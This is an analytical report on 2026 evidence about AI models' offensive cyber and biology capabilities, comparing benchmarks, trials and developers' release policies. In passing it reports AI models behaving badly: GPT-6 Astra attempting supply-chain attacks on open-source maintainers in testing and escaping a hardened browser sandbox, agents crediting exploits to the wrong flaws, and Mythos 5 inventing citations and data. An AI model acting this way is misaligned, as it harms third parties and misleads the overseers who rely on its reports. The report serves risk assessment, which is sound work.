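Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, a basic internet protocol. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total, or about $20 per run. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding it, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the formula for the cost per solved task gives $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000. Someone with $50 could pay for two runs and would have a 0.2% chance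 of finding it.

The $20,000 also paid for several dozen lesser findings, so the average cost per finding was perhaps $500. But the $20,000 excludes the wages of the people who checked the results, and Anthropic chose this search as an example, so the same money may buy less elsewhere.

Anthropic says it has thousands more high-severity and critical flaws waiting for disclosure. As evidence, it cites a check of 198 reports in which security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time and came within one level 98% of the time. The margin of error is only about four points, but a bigger problem is that the sample may not represent the rest, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its reviewers first. Its estimate of "over a thousand more critical severity vulnerabilities" assumes that reviewers would agree with the model's ratings just as often on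 the unreviewed reports.

The check also measures only how well the model rates the flaws it reported, not how many it missed or how many of the reported ones an attacker could exploit. The contractors worked from the model's reports, so its ratings may have influenced theirs, and a blind rating would be more convincing.

ExploitBench provides a firmer test of exploitation. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Each model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and software checks its exploit for 16 abilities without a human or AI judge. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview got V8 to run code of its choosing for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this in the standard harness, though one did it for two flaws with a proprietary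 harness.

Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's authors received all the transcripts and verified the results. Lee, who also studied some of the exploits, wrote that he and another expert had once discussed the plan behind one of them and dismissed it as too complex, and that Mythos Preview had executed it "cleanly and flawlessly". His opinion carries more weight than a score because he is a specialist who had considered the same problem.

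### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find flaws, exploit them and help fix them. The day before announcing it, OpenAI published the results of a search of the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the search. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines of code. Other agents read those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each flaw in isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours.

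Exploit-building agents then worked on the most promising flaws, on machines with the usual Linux protections switched on. They produced 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user root access. Many exploited the same underlying flaw. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI grouped the exploits by the patch that would block them, which left 948 groups.

In *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its system validated 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. The 948 are therefore distinct flaws with working exploits, and the patches are proposals. Kernel developers had applied fixes for only 61 of the flaws when OpenAI finished its analysis. This settles most of the disagreement among press accounts. zon.it's *GPT-6 Cyber trova 948 potenziali falle in Linux* notes that some describe 948 potential problems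 and others 948 working exploits. TechRadar's headline is *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, and The Vanguard USA relays a statement that the owners had patched all the flaws.

The Indian Express reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, which leaves 360 that somebody already knew about. Help Net Security reports that by the end of the ten-day analysis, 61 flaws had already been patched and people were reporting and discussing another 299 in public, which also adds up to 360. The most likely explanation is that other people had found those flaws at about the same time, in which case a further 43 flaws with provisional patches would be among the 299. If so, other searchers, and possibly attackers, could also find more than a third of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found.

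OpenAI spent $1,213,430 at its API prices, or about $1,280 per flaw. Like the $20,000 for OpenBSD, this includes failed attempts. If only the 588 unknown flaws are counted, the cost is about $2,060 each. Neither figure covers the researchers who reviewed every exploit and patch, and their work was necessary. In an early run the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 exploits worked and are still a concern, but a count based on the agents' own reports would have credited the wrong flaws. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check.

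The Linux search also included a comparison with an older model, which most such announcements lack. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the same system, exploited 166 flaws, 782 fewer than the newer model. The difference is therefore hard to attribute to a better harness or a neglected part of the code, although OpenAI ran both searches.

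Mozilla itself classified the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity, so the claim does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, who says the model found them after several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser. OpenAI gave Mozilla reproducible tests and proposed patches, and Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the findings. The Firefox figure can't be meaningfully added to the Linux figure, which counts only flaws with exploits.

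### Scores on ExploitGym

Both companies also use ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Four academic institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, led its development, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though some press reports call it OpenAI's own test. The model gets a description of a flaw, an input that triggers it and a remote target. It must run unauthorized code on the target and retrieve a secret string as proof. A judging model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

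That last check lowers the scores considerably. Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. Opus 4.6 retrieved it in 36 and used the intended flaw in 15. The higher count is a better guide to danger, since an attacker would not care which flaw worked, while the lower count is a better guide to skill at the assigned task.

OpenAI's scores come from several announcements. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports the oldest score, and the security company Penligent includes GPT-5.6 Sol's score in a table of launch results.

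| Model | ExploitGym score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% (15 of 898) | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% (157 of 898) | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | OpenAI, November 2026 |

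In the table, GPT-5.5-Cyber's score from June is higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber's from November, but another Penligent article reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Cyber is the better of the two on ExploitGym. The test conditions must have changed in between. Anthropic's runs had a two-hour limit and the optional defences switched off, and different settings could raise or lower a score considerably. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is nearly three times as good as Mythos Preview. The last four rows are safer to compare with one another, since OpenAI presented those results side by side in its two latest launches.

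### Where the skill comes from

Anthropic says that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because the model works much as a programmer does when hunting for an ordinary bug. Anthropic puts it in a container with a program and its source code and asks it, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where something might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, adds debugging code and tries again. The only difference is that the last step is to exploit the flaw rather than fix it, and a model that understands a flaw well enough to fix it has most of what it needs to exploit it.

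Fairly steady gains in general coding ability may have produced the jump from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits partly because an exploit is a chain of steps that must all work. If a chain has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes it in 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of its attempts. At 90% per step, it completes 35%, so raising the success rate per step by half increases the number of finished exploits almost sixtyfold. Real agents can go back and repeat a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern fits Anthropic's crash test, where simple crashes doubled while complete takeovers went from none to ten.

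It also fits what OpenAI says it found at the same stage with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model identified bugs in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, along with the building blocks of exploits, but did not put together a complete working chain on its own. A model in that position may need only a modest improvement to finish the chain, so tests that record only finished exploits would give little warning.

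In a rough comparison of OpenAI's ExploitGym scores, a new generation of general-purpose model added more than specialised training did. GPT-6 Astra scored 12.1 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, both general-purpose models. The specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 1.8 points more than Sol, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored 6.1 points more than Astra. Astra also scored about ten points more than GPT-5.6 Cyber.

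That supports Anthropic's account without proving it. A model that was not "explicitly" trained in these skills could still have had a good deal of indirect training in them, because any large collection of code and technical writing contains bug reports, patches and published exploits. OpenAI may also have included security tasks in Astra's general training. But neither company has described a way to build an excellent coding model that is poor at exploitation. If none exists, developers can only restrict the skill after training, through refusals, classifiers or limits on who may use the model.

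### The UK institute's simulated attacks

Besides writing exploits, an attacker has to explore a network, steal passwords, move between machines and remember what has worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs in the institute's first tests and in 6 of 10 in a later round. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on such multi-step simulations. It also reports continued but less striking progress on capture-the-flag challenges, smaller puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

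This is the most valuable evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to attack a whole network, because the institute has no model to sell. But the numbers are small. If the true success rate were the same in both rounds, an improvement at least as large as the one from 3 to 6 would still occur by chance about one time in five. The runs do establish that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack from beginning to end, which a benchmark of single flaws could not have shown.

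A test range is also easier to attack than a well-defended company. Its designers put in a route that leads to the goal, whereas a real network may not have one. In a company, security staff watch for unusual logins, software shuts off suspicious machines, and an intruder who is noticed may lose all access. In a range without such defenders, a clumsy attempt only wastes time. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports the institute's finding that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. This limit gives less protection to the many organisations whose networks aren't hardened.

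The rapid doubling of METR's time horizons suggests that such limits may not last long, but most of METR's tasks involve no opponent. Progress could be slower against defenders who react, and they will have new models too.

Evidence on the later models is thinner. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber as limited in November. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested the model in a mock power plant, where it found two unknown flaws in engineering software for the equipment that protects the electrical grid, but Dragos was working as OpenAI's partner. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* focuses on the model's unauthorised behaviour rather than its skill.

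### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics accept that the flaws are real but doubt that finding them took a new and dangerous model. Replication can test this. If a smaller or open-weight model recognises a published flaw in the same code, withholding the larger model protects less than its developer suggests. In a similar case, an independent security company got Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale, to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

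They reply that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. This difference matters because novice attackers lack expert guidance. Replications also start with an advantage, since anyone replicating a public flaw knows that it exists and which file to check, whereas Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files. Showing a small model the faulty lines tests whether it can recognise a flaw, but gives little evidence of how many false alarms it would raise across a whole operating system. A fair replication would give the smaller model the entire codebase and the same budget, then count both its discoveries and its mistakes.

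The sceptics still have a good case on finding flaws. Anthropic itself says that Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere its researchers looked, and it advises defenders to start with models already on sale. Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation was also brief. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5 in early May, a month after Anthropic's announcement. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Customers could not necessarily do the same with the public version of GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had put strict guardrails on it, but Anthropic could not keep the ability scarce on its own.

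Another objection is that the models remember answers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, when asked to exploit known Linux flaws, sometimes referred to published explanations of how to do it. OpenAI's results suggest that remembering could affect scores a great deal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a new internal version, in which OpenAI replaced the historical flaws with ones from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder. Either way, 39% is a better guide than 100% to how Astra would do against a flaw that nobody has written about.

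Memory cannot explain all of the results. Anthropic drew its main evidence from zero-day vulnerabilities because a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody had found. It also tested models on 12 thefts from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation. On OpenAI's newer set of flaws, Astra still did more than three times as well as Sol.

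Software maintainers are well placed to judge these claims, but few of their comments address them directly. Grinstead calls GPT-6 Cyber "a world-class model for cyberdefense". Mozilla is an early user and his praise supported OpenAI's launch, so the 81 severity ratings are better evidence than his praise. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, was more reserved. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes his update of 8 November, which said that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports and that this "sounds lovely if true". He was talking about AI fixes in general and neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 948.

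Outsiders cannot check most of the claims, and this is the hardest objection to answer. When Anthropic published its results in April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. A company in that position can announce thousands of critical vulnerabilities and ask the public to trust it, but it also has a commercial interest in a reputation for powerful models.

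Anthropic responded by publishing cryptographic commitments for over a dozen of its reports and exploits. Each commitment is a hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, and Anthropic cannot later substitute a different file, because its hash would not match. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can calculate the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact document in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that until then a hash proves nothing about the contents, and that the files "could be empty". The commitments also cover only a tiny part of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic claims to have found.

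Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's owner. The deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement, was 20 August. The hashes were still in place in mid-July. This did not break the promise, but the sceptics' objection still applied to those flaws more than three months after the announcement.

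## How far do new models help with biology, and with biological weapons?

The latest models help trained biologists, especially with searching data, designing molecules and planning experiments. The evidence that they help untrained people make a biological weapon is much weaker, and the largest public trial of that question used models from mid-2025. Claims about biology take longer to check than claims about code, because testing a design may take weeks in a laboratory.

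### Claude's enzyme system

Anthropic made one of the most prominent biology claims of 2026 on 23 September. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's new biology group told Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the genes for one such enzyme and an unknown protein sit next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

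The search used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme, so the agents can only have looked briefly at most of the enzymes. The search was still useful. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. They found that the row of repeats produces a series of short RNAs, much as CRISPR does, but they don't yet know what the system is for.

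Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who finds the results interesting but says, correctly on the evidence so far, that they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Other scientists had already described the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim to novelty depends on the repeats and the partner protein.

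Even those may not have been new. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story carried by the Irish Times, reports that a University of Copenhagen group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work. The group had worked on the system for four years without publishing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctoral research there, calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He suspects Anthropic may have used his data but says he has no proof. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the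 model towards them. Anthropic disputes his account.

The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves, but it makes the pattern more believable. Mestre dates his group's discovery to 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude, so two searches seem to have found the same sequences. It is less clear what Claude's search shows about its ability. If the model was trained on the Copenhagen drafts, it may have reproduced the answer from them, as models may do with old software flaws. The agents' full transcripts could show how one of them found the repeats, but not what was in the model's training data.

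### Proteins that worked in the laboratory

Anthropic has firmer evidence for a less publicised claim, that its models can design working proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. More than 20% of each model's designs worked across 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%, and that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

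Laboratories can measure whether a protein binds, and someone other than Anthropic took the measurements here. The models also received little human help after the first prompt, so the results are mostly due to the models and their tools. But the success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on others. Most of the targets are well studied, and the models may have had information about proteins that already bind to them. Anthropic included two newer targets, which are a better guide to how the models would do on an unfamiliar problem.

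Google has reported that enzymes designed with Gemini 4 Argon's help were active in the laboratory. Activity shows that a design works at least to some degree, but measuring Argon's contribution would require knowing how often the same scientists succeed without it.

None of this work involved dangerous material, but the ability to design a molecule with a chosen property is dual-use, because it can be the first step toward either a better drug or a more harmful toxin.

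### Written tests and expert red-teaming

No responsible tester can ask people to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed, so developers and researchers use safer tests, each of which leaves something out.

The simplest evaluations are written tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, in which a model has to work out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 tests both with difficult questions about practical virology that include images. Experts average 22.1% on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports 56% for that model, 57% for Mythos Preview, 50% for Opus 4.7 and 47% for Opus 4.8.

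These scores show that the models know a great deal of specialised virology, but not that a novice could use it. The test supplies a well-chosen picture and a well-phrased question, while a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong. The test also no longer helps Anthropic decide which models are dangerous, because all four score more than twice the 22.1% threshold that the company considers notable. Mythos 5 scores a point below Mythos Preview, although Anthropic found significant gains in its other biology tests.

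In longer tasks, a model plans a whole process and graders mark the plan against a checklist. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one such task and 0.91 on another. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on the first task, at 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that leave out small steps on the checklist, and does not think Mythos 5 is less capable. A model can therefore lose marks for leaving out steps it knows, and the score does not show whether the plan would work.

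Tests on unpublished data are more convincing, because a model can't have memorised the answers. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave models a set of RNA sequences with measurements of an unnamed property, and asked them to predict the measurements for other sequences and design better ones. It had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5's average prediction score was higher than 90% of theirs, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Anthropic calls this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous biology, which is fair because the task can be done entirely on a computer.

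In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and rate how much the model helps. Anthropic gives them a version without the usual refusals. They can follow up on a promising answer or press the model on a weak one, which a fixed test doesn't allow. Two biology experts rated Mythos 5 as at least the equal of a knowledgeable specialist. The red-teamers also found that it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, gave over-optimistic plans, and invented citations and data. It sometimes identified a scientific flaw in a request but continued anyway. An expert would catch many of these mistakes, but a novice might not.

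Red-teaming finds weaknesses that a score does not show, but its result is an opinion about what would happen. The experts judged how feasible their own plans were, and Anthropic says it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial measures uplift more directly, by giving a model to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and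 OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no protocols or teaching, and had to choose their own materials from a stock list. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

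| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

On the main measure, one fewer person succeeded in the AI group, which could easily be chance. AI users succeeded at growing cells more often, and about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates for growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and that comparison is less reliable because the people who stayed were no longer a purely random selection.

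Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. AI users also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers followed within the tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

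The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the main measure. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models of 2025 were harmless when used by novices.

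The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better models and more practised users could both increase the uplift.

Yet the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. Completing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. The researchers warn against using their estimate as a worst case, and it would be just as wrong to treat it as a forecast of successful attacks.

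### Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The warning is about a much newer model and well-funded teams with trained scientists, so it doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, a level it calls CB-1. It thinks the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but says this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

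The strongest evidence for CB-2 in the system card comes from a planning exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

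Six pairs are too few to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, but they could also do so fairly often if the specialists still had a modest advantage. Every pair used Mythos 5, so the time saved depends on the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without it.

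In another exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic attack, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. They reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages. It helped least with acquisition and production, which involve the most physical work. Anthropic's testers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic did use a control group, though a very small one, in a chemistry trial. The seven chemists with the model received better ratings than the three with only the internet.

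Based on the evidence, Mythos 5 probably speeds up a competent team's planning and design work, but it is far less clear how much it would increase the team's chance of producing a working weapon. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. The company has less reason to exaggerate here than in a product launch, because the warning came with restrictions on its own product. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that Anthropic released the public version of the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

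In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, placing it at CB-1 but below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with that conclusion based on the public evidence but criticises how Anthropic reached it. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine other dangers.

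The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic underestimated the model on the RNA task, because they think the human participants had two to ten times its resources. The June results give this some support, since Mythos 5 improved on every measure but one when Anthropic gave it eight earlier attempts to learn from, twice as many tokens and more time. Some of that gain may have come from the earlier attempts rather than the extra tokens and time, but a determined team would give the model both, just as it would choose the better harness.

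OpenAI (2026) announced in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was the company's first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That rating doesn't measure biological uplift, since a model may be excellent at exploiting software and much less useful in a laboratory. Google trained Argon to refuse harmful biological requests, which reduces what the model will do for the public but doesn't show how much it could help someone who got round the refusals. A fair comparison of the three companies' models would require testing them without safeguards, on the same biological tasks and with the same graders.

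### Is information the real obstacle?

Many sceptics think practical obstacles, rather than a lack of information, prevent biological attacks. Laboratory work requires tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Someone growing cells, for example, has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and time, none of which a chatbot can supply.

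The novice trial gives this view some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Forecasters also overrated AI's effect. Before the results came in, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. They underestimated how hard the tasks were for both groups, and they also expected AI to more than double the success rate. Expert red-teamers make a similar prediction when they judge how far a model's plan would get someone, so their ratings may also be too high.

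But one result from the trial counts against the sceptics. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends so much on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, and the AI group was held back partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Mythos 5's results on the RNA task suggest that newer models are better at working with sequences, although its red-teamers still found basic errors. If those errors become rarer, novices could get further even without better hands-on skills.

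Those who test models also reply that the size of the obstacle depends on the attacker. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state programme already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so a shortage of tacit skill hinders it much less than it hinders a lone novice. It may still lack a particular specialist, and Mythos 5 seemed to fill that kind of gap in the crop exercise. Anthropic also found that people who know more science get more out of the model.

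Both sides have a good case because they are mostly talking about different people. For novices, the sceptics have the better evidence so far, though it is more than a year old. For expert teams, Anthropic's warning is plausible, but its biology exercises produced only written plans. A stronger test would have a large group of trained scientists carry a harmless project through to a working result in the laboratory, with half of them given a current model. It would probably need more people than its planners first expect, given how far off the forecasts were in 2025.

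## Who decides that a model is too capable for general release?

The developer nearly always decides, under a safety policy it wrote. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, and capability thresholds are one of the elements they share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require stronger safeguards for more capable models, but don't treat any level of capability as a reason never to release one. The developer therefore judges both the model's capability and its safeguards, and the decision depends more on whether the safeguards are good enough.

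### The parts of a capability threshold

A threshold consists of a described ability, a test for it, a judgement about the results and a required response. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, describes two abilities, either of which would place a model at Critical, the company's highest level for cybersecurity. The first is building working zero-day exploits, without human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

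OpenAI tests for this with benchmarks and with exercises in which security experts set the model to work on real software. No score can settle the matter, because words such as "many" and "hardened" have no agreed measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Two systems are arguably not "many", but OpenAI judged that these results and its other evidence were enough. That judgement triggered a requirement for safeguards both during development and before release.

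A model's abilities can also grow between full assessments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore includes alert thresholds, which should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the company concludes that the model is still far below that level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. That is sensible when the threshold was set too low, but Google DeepMind both sets the threshold and decides whether to move it.

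### Three policies compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind has critical levels for severe harm and, in some fields, a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. At the critical levels, it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

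| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Biology | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens unprecedented new routes | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Tracked: gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help for significant harm. Critical: gives them enough help for severe harm |
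| Cybersecurity | High: same general definition. Critical: the two descriptions above | No threshold | Critical: gives enough help with high-impact attacks for severe harm |
| Before general release | High and Critical: safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk | CB-1: misuse classifiers, vetted exemptions, red-teaming and security for the model's weights. CB-2: protections at least as strong, covering more uses | An internal body accepts the remaining risk; at a critical level it also needs a safety case |
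| Before internal use | Critical: safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release | No separate condition for biology | Security for the weights, but no safeguards against misuse |
| Who decides | Management, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |

The gap in Anthropic's column is surprising because Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview over its cyber abilities. Its policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic therefore decided on the best-known restricted release of 2026 outside its own thresholds. A developer can be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders have no published standard for checking whether Anthropic was right to end the restriction in June.

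The three developers also differ on internal use. OpenAI's rule for Critical models starts to apply during development, since a model that can attack well-defended systems could do so from inside the company. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to manage the risk of staff misusing a model, but it requires extra measures for high-risk internal use when a model might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic covers some internal models in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, so it can publicly explain a decision to use a model internally well after making it.

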